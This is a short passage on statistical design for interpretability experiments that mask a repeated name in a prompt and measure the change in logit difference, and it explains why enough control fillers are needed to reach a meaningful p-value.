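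A better design uses several coherent fillers of the same length, puts them in more than one place and reports every result, because fillers that push the logit difference in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose masking the second "John" lowers the logit difference by 2.9, while masking five control words changes it by between −0.9 and +0.2. Masking the repeated name clearly has a larger effect than masking any of the control words, but by the formula Huang used for control heads, five controls cannot give a p-value below 1/6, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19.
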